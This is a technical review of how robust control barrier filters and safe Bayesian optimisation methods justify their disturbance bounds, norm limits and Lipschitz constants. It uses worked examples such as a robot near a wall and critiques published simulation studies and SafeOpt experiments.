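A theorem justifies using the reverse Weibull distribution. The maxima of ever larger batches can converge to only three kinds of distribution, and the reverse Weibull is the only one with a finite upper end. In a two-dimensional simulation, the fitted upper end was 0.117 and the margin was 0.0007, which gave an error bound of 0.215. Across 70 trials with random start and goal states, the largest deviation from a planned path was 0.199, so the bound held without being overly conservative.

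The 97.5% probability holds only if the samples are independent and the dynamics contain no randomness. With random dynamics, the same input could produce two different outcomes, which would give an infinite slope. Knuth and colleagues also note that the probability is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches. Their planner needs three such constants, which lowers the overall probability to about 93%. The test in the fourth step offers limited protection because it compares the fitted curve only with maxima that the engineer has already observed. If the function has a narrow bump that no batch has sampled, the maxima and the test result are the same as they would be without the bump.

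### Learning the model from a known disturbance limit

**Set membership** works in the other direction. The engineer assumes a limit on the disturbance and uses it to narrow down the model. Suppose a system follows x⁺ = ax + w at each step, where a is unknown and the engineer assumes |w| ≤ 0.1. If the state goes from 1 to 0.85, then a must lie between 0.75 and 0.95, because any other value would need a larger disturbance. If the state later goes from 2 to 1.5, then a must lie between 0.7 and 0.8. Together, the observations leave a range of 0.75 to 0.8, which further data can narrow but not widen.

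The range is certain to contain the true a if the assumed limit is correct. *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (Li, Yu et al., 2024) points out that the disturbances need not be random. But suppose that a is really 0.85 and that the second step included a disturbance of −0.2, twice the assumed limit. The two observations would be exactly those above, and the method would return a narrow range that excludes the true value, with no sign of a problem in the calculation. A controller built on that range would be robust for a set of systems that does not include the real one.

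To learn the disturbance limit from the same data, the engineer could use an estimator that Li and colleagues analyse. It picks the model with the smallest worst residual and takes that residual as the limit. In the example, a = 0.783 explains both steps with disturbances of about 0.067, so the estimate is 0.067, although the true disturbances were 0 and −0.2. Li and colleagues prove that the estimate never exceeds the true limit and approaches it over time. They then add a correction that makes the estimate an upper bound on the true limit with a chosen probability.

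The correction relies on an assumption about how often disturbances come close to their limit. If w is uniformly distributed between −0.2 and 0.2, one disturbance in 20 lies within 0.02 of the upper end, and 100 observations will almost certainly include one. If the disturbance is usually small and gets that close only once in 10,000 steps, 100 observations will miss it 99% of the time. Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Boeing 747 with disturbances drawn from uniform and cut-off bell-shaped distributions, and the corrected estimate approached the true limit from above, as the theory predicts. Both distributions satisfy the assumption by design. Real wind may not satisfy it, and measurements taken only in calm weather cannot show whether it does.

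Xu and Li (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems*, extend the analysis to any convex disturbance set and call this kind of assumption "boundary-visiting". They warn that if the assumed set is larger than the true one, the range of possible models may never shrink to a single point. Engineers who use set membership in adaptive barrier functions, which update their model while the machine runs, therefore have a reason to choose a tight disturbance limit, but a limit that is too tight can exclude the true model.

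### Counting samples without an exceedance

An engineer can avoid all assumptions about smoothness by asking how often the error exceeds r, instead of how large it can become. Suppose that a fraction p of all steps have an error above r, and that the engineer checks n steps drawn independently from the conditions in which the machine will operate. The probability of finding no exceedance is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this falls below 5% when

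n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1.

If none of 299 sampled residuals exceeds r, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of steps have a residual above r. The same number of samples is enough if the engineer sets r to the largest residual among them. This holds for any error distribution and for machines of any dimension, and the samples can be collected in an afternoon.

A bound that holds at 99% of steps is much weaker than the worst-case bound the safety theorem needs. A controller that runs at 100 steps a second with a 1% exceedance rate has, on average, one exceedance every second. If the steps are independent, it gets through a full second without one only 37% of the time, and through ten seconds almost never.

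Steps are rarely independent, though. A gust lasts for many steps, and 299 consecutive samples cover only three seconds, so an engineer could collect all of them during a lull. Dependence also affects whether exceedances cause a collision. In the wall example, a push of 0.3 m/s takes 1.1 seconds to drive the robot from its resting point to the wall, so a single exceedance lasting a hundredth of a second has almost no effect. But the same 1% could come as two continuous seconds of strong wind every 200 seconds, which would be long enough to push the robot to the wall.

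Counting whole hours instead of time steps does not require assuming that the steps within an hour are independent. If separate hours of operation are independent, then 59 hours without an exceedance support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the next hour has at least a 95% chance of passing without one. To say the same about the next 1,000 hours, the engineer would need 59 periods of 1,000 hours each without an exceedance, or almost seven years of continuous running.

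A count of exceedances also leaves out their size, which determines how far h can fall. *Learning Robustness with Bounded Failure* (Bujarbaruah, Shetty and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with four measured disturbances: −1, −0.2, 0.5 and 1. It describes two distributions equally likely to produce these values. Both spread 80% of disturbances evenly between −1 and 1, but the first spreads the rest out to ±2 and the second out to ±11. To cover 90% of disturbances, an engineer would have to assume a limit of 1.5 for the first distribution and 6 for the second.

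Bujarbaruah and colleagues conclude that guarantees of this kind are impossible without an assumption about the distribution. Their conclusion is right for four samples but too strong in general. With 19 independent samples, a twentieth is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it falls outside the range of the others at most 2 times in 20. This gives at least 90% coverage for any distribution, on average over repeated experiments, and conformal prediction builds on the same ranking argument. Their example shows, however, that no such method can determine how far outside the range the remaining samples will lie. They instead assume a family of distributions with a few unknown parameters, such as all uniform distributions, and estimate the parameters.

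**Scenario sampling** extends the counting argument from a single number to a whole barrier function. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, apply it to systems that have no written model, only a simulator or recorded steps. They draw N independent states, observe where the system goes from each, and search for a barrier function that satisfies the barrier condition at every sample. In the version without control inputs, if the function has m adjustable coefficients, the condition fails on at most a fraction α of the region, with confidence 1 − β, provided that

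N ≥ (2/α)(ln(1/β) + m + 1).

With ten coefficients, α = 1% and β = 5%, this comes to 2,800 samples. The number is larger than 299 because a flexible function can fit the samples without fitting the rest of the region. Reducing β from 5% to one in a million raises the number only to about 5,000. The formula contains neither a Lipschitz constant nor the dimension of the system.

In return, Wu and colleagues guarantee only that from most states in the computed set, not all, the system will still be in the set one step later. If that set fills half of the sampled region, a failure rate of 1% over the region can mean 2% within the set. These percentages are shares of volume, not of time, so a robot whose task keeps bringing it back to the same few states near a wall could spend most of its time in the 2% where the guarantee fails.

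### Rejecting a bound

One good measurement can prove that r is too small, but no finite set of measurements can prove that it is large enough. Control theorists use this asymmetry in **model invalidation**, where they test whether a model, together with its assumed limits on noise and disturbance, could have produced the observed data. Jin and colleagues trace the idea of testing a set of admissible models to a 1992 paper by Smith and Doyle. If no permitted combination of noise and disturbance reproduces the data, at least one of the assumptions is false. If some combination does, the model has passed only that test, and a different model might have passed it too.

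In the set-membership example, a third step from 1 to 0.95 would require a to lie between 0.85 and 1.05. No value of a satisfies all three observations, so the engineer learns that the disturbance limit of 0.1 is wrong or that the system is not of the form x⁺ = ax + w, but cannot tell which from the data.

Jin and colleagues build such a test for systems known only from noisy samples. Each sample, combined with a Lipschitz constant and the noise limits, restricts the values the unknown function can take nearby. Together, the samples give an upper and a lower envelope for the function. The test checks whether a new trajectory can fit between these envelopes. Jin and colleagues state that it can reject a model but cannot validate one.

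Their simulation shows how lenient the test can be. They collected data from three vehicles that steered towards the centre of their group, then tested 20 trajectories of vehicles that steered away from it. With the smallest data sets, the test did not reject the wrong model for any of the 20 trajectories, because the envelopes were so far apart that almost any motion fit between them. More data brought the envelopes closer together, and the test rejected more trajectories.

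A machine can run a simpler version of this test while it operates by comparing each residual with r. Suppose the distance sensor on the robot at the wall can be wrong by up to e, and the check uses two readings taken a time T apart. The change in distance divided by T, minus the average commanded speed, gives the average push during that interval, with an error of up to 2e/T. If the sensor can be wrong by 1 mm and the readings are a hundredth of a second apart, this error can reach 0.2 m/s, which is as large as r. An alarm triggered by any residual above 0.2 m/s could then go off when the real push was only 0.05 m/s, well within the assumed bound.

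To avoid false alarms, the check should wait for a residual above r + 2e/T. Noise can also hide part of a real push, so the check is certain to detect a steady push d only if d − 2e/T is above that threshold, which means

T > 4e/(d − r).

For a push of 0.3 m/s and a sensor error of 1 cm, detection takes 0.4 seconds. By then, a robot that started at rest 20 cm from the wall is 10 cm away. If the alarm raises r to 0.4, the filter commands 0.3 m/s away from the wall, which cancels the push and holds the robot there. With a sensor error of 3 cm, detection can take 1.2 seconds, but the robot hits the wall after 1.1 seconds. A robot whose motors can deliver only 0.25 m/s would hit the wall even with an early alarm.

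Averaging over a longer interval reduces the noise but hides short pushes. A push of 0.5 m/s that lasts a tenth of a second averages only 0.125 m/s over 0.4 seconds, so the check misses it even though 0.5 m/s is more than twice the assumed bound.

The check is more useful when the robot is far from the wall. A gust that strikes the robot 5 m from the wall is harmless, but it produces as large a residual as it would at the wall. An engineer who logs residuals throughout a robot's life can therefore discover that r is too small before it matters, provided that conditions far from the wall resemble those near it. They probably do for wind in an open hall, but the log will contain little warning of an error that appears only when the robot brakes hard in front of an obstacle.

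## How published studies choose their bounds

Researchers usually test robust barrier filters in simulation and choose the disturbance themselves, so they seldom have to infer a worst case from measurements. The examples below come from a few hand-picked papers published between 2023 and 2025, so they illustrate how researchers arrive at a bound but not how common each practice is.

### Disturbances made to fit the bound

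The easiest way to get a correct bound is to calculate it from the simulator's settings. Lutkus, Chong and Lindemann (2025), in *Nonconvex Obstacle Avoidance using Efficient Sampling-Based Distance Functions*, simulate a three-wheeled robot avoiding two overlapping rectangles. The disturbance has three components, each a random number between −0.4 and 0.4. Its maximum length is therefore 0.4√3, or about 0.69, and the filter uses this as its bound, so the theorem's premise is true by construction. Lutkus and colleagues describe knowing such an upper bound as standard in robust control.

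Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2023), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, do the same for a simulated wheeled robot that must stay at least 5 m from an obstacle. They assume that the robot drifts by at most 0.3 m/s along each axis and that its measured position is off by at most 0.5 m, and they draw the errors for 100 runs from those ranges. The robot never came closer than 6.1 m, and its closest approach was typically about 7.7 m, compared with 5.1 m for an ordinary filter in a simulation without errors. The paper reports an average loss of free space of 32.6 m, but its h is a difference of squared distances, so the loss is about 2.5 m. A robot that keeps this far away could probably withstand larger errors than the assumed ones, so the absence of violations is little evidence for the bounds of 0.3 m/s and 0.5 m.

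Das, Wei and Burdick (2023), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Uncertainty Estimation*, instead choose the bounds first. For a simulated multirotor drone, they limit the model error to 0.1 and its rate of change to 0.1. They then try ten versions of the error, with different drag and input losses, all within these limits.

Simulations like these can expose mistakes in the proof or the code and show how much the safety margin reduces performance, but they cannot show that the bound would hold on a real machine. Random disturbances are also a mild test of the filter, because pushes in changing directions largely cancel out. Suppose the filter of the robot at the wall is designed for disturbances up to r = 0.05 m/s, but the true disturbance is redrawn at random between −0.2 and 0.2 m/s every hundredth of a second. The robot settles about 5 cm from the wall and usually stays within 1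 cm of that position. A simulation would therefore almost never show a collision, even though a steady push of 0.2 m/s would drive the same robot into the wall.

Nanayakkara and colleagues use a harsher test for a simulated robot in a corridor, distorting the state estimate so that the robot always appears to be further inside the safe set than it is. An ordinary barrier filter fails at an error size of only 0.1. Their robust filter has two margin settings. They suggest starting with small values and raising them until the filter is robust enough or the motors reach their limits. If the motors reach their limits first, those limits determine the margin, whatever the size of the disturbance. High settings can also make the robot too conservative to be useful. With both settings at 2 and an error of 0.1, it stays near the middle of the corridor and does not follow its planned path.

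### Trial runs and physical reasoning

When the model error depends on the state and the command, its largest value is harder to read off the simulator's settings. Das and colleagues meet this problem in a simulated cruise control, where the error in the car's acceleration is

(2 sin(2πt) + 0.2F + 0.5u) / M.

Here F is the drag, u is the controller's commanded force and M is the car's mass. They ran the simulation for "possible scenarios" and got limits of 12 m/s² on the error and 26 m/s³ on its rate of change. For an ordinary car, the first two terms come to less than 0.1 m/s². If the figure of 12 came directly from the runs, nearly all of it must be due to the third term, which would require a commanded force large enough to accelerate the modelled car at about 24 m/s², more than twice the acceleration of gravity. The bound therefore depends heavily on how the controller behaved in those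 runs.

In *Robust Control Barrier Functions using Uncertainty Estimation with Application to Mobile Robots*, Das and Burdick (2024) obtain limits in the same way for a simulated motor that turns a load through a spring. From "numerous scenarios" they get 1.4 for the model error and 0.6 for its rate of change. They formally assume that these limits hold for every state and every permitted command, but their formulas contradict this. Part of the model error is 2.5 times the motor torque. At the starting state, the error stays below 1.4 only if the torque is between about −0.40 and 0.56 N·m, but the motor can deliver 1.96 N·m in either direction. At full torque the error is about 5, more than three times the limit.

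This may not have affected the reported simulation, because the proof uses the limit only at the states and commands that actually occur. Das and Burdick report that their estimation error stayed within its theoretical bound. But the filter does not keep the torque within the narrower range, so the torque could exceed that range in a different task.

The paper's second example is a real tracked robot on a 25° slope with patches of carpet. The robot slips when only one track is on a patch. The paper bounds the model error by 1.5 and its rate of change by 0.5, but does not explain where these values came from.

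A designer could derive part of the bound from physics. If the robot travels at speed v but slips sideways by an angle β, the velocity error is 2v sin(β/2). The robot's top speed is 0.5 m/s, so a slip angle of 45° causes an error of at most 0.38 m/s, and no slip angle can cause more than 1 m/s. The designer can trust this limit without collecting any data. But the robot can also slide along its direction of travel, and bounding that error requires a lower limit on the tracks' friction, which the designer would have to measure or assume. With no grip at all, a robot on a 25° slope would accelerate downhill at 4.1 m/s², about eight times the assumed rate limit.

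The table lists these examples and a filter by Wang and colleagues that does not use a disturbance bound. Where the table gives two limits, the second is for the rate of change.

| Example | What the limit covers | Value | Origin of the value | Test on data not used to set it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lutkus and colleagues, simulated three-wheeled robot | Disturbance | 0.69 | Range of the simulated disturbance | No, same range |
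| Oruganti and colleagues, simulated wheeled robot | Drift; position error | 0.3 m/s per axis; 0.5 m | Assumed | No, 100 runs within the same ranges |
| Das and colleagues, simulated multirotor | Model error and its rate | 0.1; 0.1 | Chosen | No, ten errors made to respect the limits |
| Das and colleagues, simulated cruise control | Model error and its rate | 12 m/s²; 26 m/s³ | Simulation runs | None reported |
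| Das and Burdick, simulated motor and spring | Model error and its rate | 1.4; 0.6 | Simulation runs | None reported |
| Das and Burdick, real tracked robot | Model error and its rate | 1.5; 0.5 | Not stated | Robot test, but unclear whether independent |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues, simulated corridor robot | Error in the state estimate | None in the filter | Margin tuned by hand | Misleading errors of several sizes |
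| Wang and colleagues, simulated cruise control | Disturbance | None in the filter, but must be finite | Not needed | Random and smooth simulated disturbances |

No simulated example with a numerical bound includes a test that could have shown the bound to be too small. Some researchers use measurements from real machines, including small laboratory robots and a truck, and others use conformal prediction to calculate r from recorded errors.

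### Hand-picked multipliers and local slopes

A Gaussian-process filter needs a multiplier β for the standard deviation, and a designer who cannot justify a norm limit B may instead set β to a round number such as 2. Fiedler and colleagues point out that implementations of safe Bayesian optimisation, a related method for tuning machines without unsafe trials, typically rely on such heuristics, which invalidate the safety guarantee.

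A hand-picked multiplier is still an assumption about the unknown function. In the earlier worked example, β was B + 0.42, so setting β to 2 assumes that the function's norm is at most 1.58. This rules out even a single kernel-shaped bump of height 2.

*MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad, 2025) trains a controller for a simulated flexible aircraft wing. After training, a filter uses Lipschitz continuity to interpolate between actions already certified as safe. The guarantee covers states near those in the training data, and how near they must be depends on the Lipschitz constant.

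A designer who does not know the constant could approximate it while the machine runs, by changing the current state slightly in a simulator and dividing the change in output by the change in state. This takes little computing time, but it gives only the slope at the current state. For f(x) = x + 0.05 sin(20πx), the slope is 1 at x = 0.025 but 4.14 at x = 0. A more precise simulator would not help, because the slope of 1 is already correct at x = 0.025. For a safety proof, the constant has to cover every state between the current one and the states to which the filter extends its conclusion.

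### Estimating the disturbance online

A **disturbance observer** is a more serious attempt to avoid a fixed bound. It is a small program that estimates the model error ε while the machine runs, by comparing the machine's motion with the model's prediction. The estimate ε̂ follows the true error at a rate λ that the designer chooses:

dε̂/dt = λ(ε − ε̂).

The filter adds ε̂ to its model, so the safety margin only has to cover what the estimate misses. Suppose the error is at most r at the start, the estimate starts at zero, and the error never changes faster than ρ per second. Then

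‖ε − ε̂‖ ≤ r e^(−λt) + (ρ/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)).

The first term soon becomes negligible, and ρ/λ replaces r in the robust condition. The designer now uses a bound on how fast the error changes instead of a bound on its size.

The margin can shrink considerably as a result. In the cruise control of Das and colleagues, λ is 100 per second, so the long-run limit is 26/100 = 0.26 m/s² instead of 12. For the tracked robot, λ is 4 and the limit falls from 1.5 to 0.125, ignoring sensor noise. Das and Burdick also assume a known limit on that noise, which adds directly to the estimation error, and a faster observer cannot reduce this part of the error.

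An observer also works for errors larger than the designer expected, as long as they change slowly. If the robot at the wall has an observer with λ = 5 per second and the designer assumes ρ = 0.1 m/s², the long-run margin is 0.02 m/s. A steady wind of 0.3 m/s drove the robot into the wall when r was fixed at 0.2, but with the observer the robot settles 2 cm from the wall once the estimate has converged.

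Suppose instead that this robot is at rest 2 cm from the wall when a sudden gust starts pushing it towards the wall at the full 0.2 m/s. The observer's estimate is still zero, and the robot hits the wall after 0.16 seconds. With the fixed bound of 0.2 m/s, the robot would have been at rest 20 cm away, and the same gust would never have driven it into the wall. The observer lets the robot work closer to the wall but leaves it less room if the rate limit is wrong.

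Wang and colleagues object that observer-based filters need disturbances that change smoothly, with known limits on their rates of change, and that real wind gusts usually do not. Even for smooth disturbances, a rate limit may be no easier to live with than a size limit. One of their simulated disturbances is

2 sin(5t) + 1.5 cos(10t) metres per second.

The disturbance never exceeds 3.5 m/s but can change at about 22 m/s². ρ/λ is therefore smaller than the fixed 3.5 m/s bound only if the observer's λ is above 6.4 per second. In the paper's simulation with this disturbance, an observer-based filter was less cautious than one that used the fixed bound.

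The controller's own commands can also break the rate limit. In Das and Burdick's motor example, the model error includes a term equal to 2.5 times the torque, so a limit of 0.6 allows the torque to change by only 0.24 N·m per second if everything else stays constant. A digital controller changes its command in jumps, and the error changes instantly at each one, so strictly speaking no finite rate limit holds, although the effect may be negligible if the jumps are small.

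The size limit does not disappear entirely either. Das and Burdick offer a version of their filter whose condition contains ρ but not r, and they present this as an advantage when r is unknown. But the proof requires the machine to start far enough inside the safe set that

h ≥ σ_V‖ε − ε̂‖²/2,

where σ_V is a design parameter. The estimate starts at zero, so the initial estimation error is the entire model error. With their settings for the tracked robot, σ_V = 1 and r = 1.5, a designer can be sure of meeting this condition only if h is at least 1.125 at the start. Someone with no idea of r could not check it.

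Das and Burdick say engineers can learn both limits from simulations or tests, but leave a data-driven method for estimating the rate limit to future work. Das and colleagues also plan to estimate both limits with Gaussian processes. Oruganti and colleagues suggest learning their disturbance bounds with observers or Gaussian processes, both of which need assumptions of their own.

### A filter without a disturbance bound

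Wang and colleagues go further and claim that their filter with a reciprocal margin, described earlier, needs no information about the disturbance. Their formula replaces a term proportional to D², where D is the largest disturbance, with one proportional to 1/h. Close enough to the boundary, 1/h exceeds any multiple of D², however large D is, so the proof does not require knowing D.

The claim is correct in that D does not appear in the controller, but the theorem still assumes that some finite D exists. It also assumes that the machine starts strictly inside the safe set and inside several other sets that the method constructs from h, and that the controller can command any input, however large.

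Wang and colleagues also note that the filter is defined only strictly inside its safe set. Real controllers update their commands at intervals, so a robot can cross the boundary between updates. Suppose the robot at the wall has a reciprocal margin of 0.01/x and updates its command every 0.1 seconds, the interval that Oruganti and colleagues use. In a steady wind of 0.3 m/s, it rests 3 cm from the boundary, again a line on the floor. If the wind rises to 0.7 m/s just after an update, the robot moves 4 cm before the next one and ends up 1 cm past the line. There, x and the margin are both negative, and the filter permits a command of −0.99 m/s, which is directed away from the safe set and is almost the nominal controller's full speed. A filter with a fixed margin would have commanded the robot back towards the safe set.

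The method therefore depends on update speed as well as motor strength. It may still suit a machine with powerful motors and a fast controller in unpredictable wind, but the designer has to estimate the largest disturbance to decide how powerful the motors and how fast the controller need to be.

### How researchers regard the practice

Published studies typically simply assume a disturbance bound, as the review by Garg and colleagues does. In their overview of earlier work, Wang and colleagues write that almost all existing robust designs require a known disturbance bound, but that real disturbances often have no known bound.

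Researchers who criticise fixed bounds mostly worry that the bounds are too large. Das and Burdick write that a constant bound may be hard to tune and usually makes the controller too cautious. Wang and colleagues write that worst-case designs keep the machine far from the boundary, and that a large bound can leave the filter with no permitted command. Both complaints are fair, but they encourage designers to seek smaller margins, and a bound that is too small is much harder to notice than one that is too large.

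The practice has a reasonable defence. A theorem of the form "if the error stays within r, the machine stays safe" holds whether or not any particular machine meets the condition. The engineers who install the method choose r, because they know the machine and its surroundings. A simulation whose disturbance stays within the bound is then an appropriate test, since any safety violation would reveal a fault in the proof or the program. Das and Burdick also argue that limits on the error and its rate of change are reasonable assumptions for many practical systems, such as wheeled robots, aircraft and ships.

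This defence is enough for the theorem, but a reported test on a real machine needs more justification. On the slope, an ordinary barrier filter let the tracked robot leave the safe set, while Das and Burdick's filter kept it inside. They also compared the robot's measured motion with the model and found that the estimation error stayed within its theoretical bound. This is good evidence that the limits of 1.5 and 0.5 were adequate for that run. But readers cannot tell whether they fixed these limits beforehand or adjusted them after seeing how the robot slipped. An engineer with a different robot or a wetter slope also has no procedure for choosing new limits.

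## Simulations run with deliberately wrong bounds

Researchers know the true bound in a simulation, so they can give an algorithm a wrong one and count how often it fails. Fiedler and colleagues did this on a large scale with SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes machines by trial and error. Other researchers have used SafeOpt to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation, where a single bad trial can do damage.

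SafeOpt chooses settings, such as controller gains, between runs of a machine, whereas a barrier filter chooses commands during a run. But barrier filters built on Gaussian processes, such as the one by Capone and colleagues or the one in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling* (2025), rely on the same kind of interval, μ ± βσ, to bound the unknowns.

### How SafeOpt uses the interval

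Each setting x has an unknown performance f(x), and a setting is safe if f(x) is at least some threshold τ. SafeOpt starts from a setting that the user knows to be safe. After each trial it fits a Gaussian process to the noisy results, and it adds a new setting x′ to its safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies

μ(x) − βσ(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ τ,

where L is a Lipschitz constant of f. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, it tries the most uncertain one next.

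If f lies inside the interval everywhere, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting. As in the formula given earlier, the multiplier β that guarantees this with probability 1 − p is the norm bound B plus a noise term. The version that Fiedler and colleagues recommend is

β = B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(D/p)).

R is the bound on the noise, as before, and λ is the noise variance that the regression assumes. D is the determinant of the identity matrix plus K/λ, where K is the matrix of kernel values for every pair of trials. The user can compute D from the trials but has to supply B.

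Programmers had set β by hand, to 2, 3 or 4, partly because older formulas contained a quantity that is hard to compute and often gave intervals so wide that the algorithm could not explore. A multiplier of 2 is familiar because a normally distributed quantity stays within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time, but that figure applies to a single point, and SafeOpt needs the function to stay inside the interval at every point.

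### What happens when β is too small

The first experiment tested the interval alone. Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of exactly 10 and drew 10,000 data sets from each, with 100 noisy measurements per set. They checked whether the interval with β = 2 contained the whole function. It failed for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

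Counts between 0 and 10,000 that average 2,727 can have a standard deviation of at most about 4,450, which occurs only if every count is either 0 or 10,000. The standard deviation here is close to that maximum, so the interval must have failed nearly always for some functions and hardly ever for others. An engineer has only one unknown function, so repeating the measurements would not average out the risk.

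The test's design may explain part of this pattern. According to the paper, the measurements were all taken between 0 and 1, but the check covered −2 to 2. Far from the data, σ returns to 1 and the interval to ±2, so the interval fails for any function that goes outside that range there, whatever the measurements were. SafeOpt stays closer to its data, so these failures don't necessarily lead to unsafe trials.

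The second experiment ran SafeOpt itself. With β = 2 on one function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs tried an unsafe setting. On the same function, none did when β came from the proven formula with the true norm of 10. When the formula used an assumed norm of 2.5, a quarter of the true value, 1,338 runs tried an unsafe setting, although the formula was supposed to limit such runs to 1%, or 100.

These figures match the worst of the 100 functions in the paper's wider comparison, shown below. Performance is 0% at the safety threshold and 100% at the best possible setting. The last row is for LoSBO, an alternative that does not use the norm for safety.

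| Algorithm and assumption | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average function | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm 10 (true) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

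The guarantee is a failure rate of at most 1% for each function separately. With an assumed norm of 2.5, the rate for the worst function was more than 13 times that, although the average across functions was below 1%. A researcher who tested many random functions and looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the guarantee held.

The wrong bounds also performed better. With the true norm, 30% of runs never got started, and the final settings were worse than with β = 2. Someone tuning the assumed norm for good results would therefore move it away from the true value and, for most functions, see few or no unsafe trials.

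Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, varied the ratio of the assumed norm to the true norm. SafeOpt made no unsafe trials when the ratio was at least 1 and the kernel was correct, but more than 10% of its trials were unsafe when the ratio was below 1. More than 10% were also unsafe at higher ratios when they gave SafeOpt a kernel three times too wide, which assumes a smoother function than the real one.

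Because the norm depends on the kernel, a value that is correct for one kernel can be far too small for another. Fiedler and colleagues also tried a kernel that was four times too wide, with the same norm of 10. They report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs but in only 9.43% of runs for the worst function. An average cannot exceed the worst case, so one of these numbers must be wrong, but both are far above 1%.

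### Why engineers cannot supply the norm

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the many exact expressions for the RKHS norm and found none that engineers could use to calculate its value from realistic knowledge, except in trivial cases. Some expressions require the function's exact value at every point. Others calculate the norm from the function's frequency content and penalize high frequencies heavily.

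The frequency version shows the difficulty best. For the common bell-shaped kernel with length scale ℓ, a long ripple of wavelength w has a norm larger than that of a slow swell of the same height and extent by a factor of roughly

e^((πℓ/w)²).

The factor is about 12 if the wavelength is twice the length scale, and about 19,000 if the two are equal. In the second case, a ripple a thousandth as high as the swell would have a norm 19 times the swell's. An engineer may know from experience how strongly a car's drag varies with speed, but not whether the curve has ripples too small to matter for driving.

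A very large B does not solve the problem either. Doubling the norm from 10 to 20 raised the share of runs that never got started from 30% to 68%. A large β would likewise make a barrier filter too cautious. Fiedler and colleagues add that users have no sense of the norm's scale, so they cannot tell whether 20 or 2,000 would be cautious for their machine.

### Replacing the norm with a slope

Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), which keeps the Gaussian process for deciding which safe setting to try but not for deciding what is safe. Suppose a trial at x gives the measurement y = f(x) + ε, and the noise ε is never larger than E. LoSBO then adds every x′ that satisfies

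y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ τ.

The proof takes one line. Since f changes by at most L per unit of distance,

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L|x − x′| = y − ε − L|x − x′| ≥ y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ τ.

The proof uses neither β nor the kernel, so the user can tune both freely. In the table, LoSBO has no unsafe runs, almost always gets started, and finds the best settings.

The absence of unsafe runs was to be expected, because Fiedler and colleagues chose bounds that made the assumptions true. They computed the steepest slope from the function itself and added 10%, and they set E to twice the largest possible noise. A user with an unknown function can't do either. For example, if the threshold is 0, the measurement is 0.5, E is 0.1 and the user assumes L = 2, LoSBO treats every setting within 0.2 of the measured one as safe. If the true slope reaches 5, the performance at that distance could be as low as −0.6.

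Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit are usually unknown too, and that estimating the constant is itself a delicate problem. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, agree that the constant cannot be determined from data in this setting, because the trials needed to estimate it would already have to be safe. They suggest deriving it from physics or a detailed simulation, and leave practitioners to judge whether it is reliable.

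LoSBO is still an improvement, because the original SafeOpt needed a Lipschitz constant as well as the norm. However, LoSBO needs a strict limit on the noise, whereas SafeOpt's proof covers normally distributed noise, which has no largest value. But engineers can at least discuss a slope or a sensor error in physical units.

Zhang and colleagues instead allow some unsafe trials. Their algorithm raises β after an unsafe trial and lowers it after safe ones. If unsafe trials become too frequent, β becomes infinite, and the algorithm returns to the settings known to be safe at the start. With 20 trials and a tolerated rate of 10%, it makes at most two unsafe trials for any function, provided it classifies every trial correctly as safe or unsafe. This suits tasks where an unsafe trial means a poor result rather than a crash.

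### Estimating the norm from data

Exact measurements give only a lower limit on the norm. The true function's norm is at least as large as the smallest norm of any function that passes through the measurements, which a computer can find. If the only measurement is a value of 2 and the kernel peaks at 1, the norm is at least 2, but it could be 2,000. SafeOpt needs an upper limit, which requires an assumption about the function between the measurements.

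*PACSBO* generates random functions that fit the measurements to within the noise, averages their norms, and adds a margin to account for using a finite number of functions. The result is an upper bound on the true norm with a chosen probability, provided that the expected norm of such random functions is at least as large as the true norm.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a tighter method. The method generates 1,000 random functions, discards the few with the largest norms and takes the largest remaining norm as B, unless a neural network's estimate of the norm is higher, in which case B is raised to at least that estimate. With the paper's settings, a theorem gives 99% confidence that B has at least a 90% probability of being large enough.

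In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the new method underestimated the norm twice. In another simulation, where the true norm was 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials when it assumed a norm of 1 and failed to find the optimum in time when it assumed 25. The new method stayed safe and found the optimum.

The theorem assumes that the true function's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to access to the process by which nature produces functions. Each generated function is a sum of kernel bumps, some chosen to fit the data and the rest given random heights between −1 and 1. A user who allowed heights between −2 and 2 would double the norm of the random part. The user therefore no longer guesses the norm but still has to choose the numbers that determine it. The 200 test functions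 were also sums of randomly placed bumps, so the test did not cover true functions of another kind.

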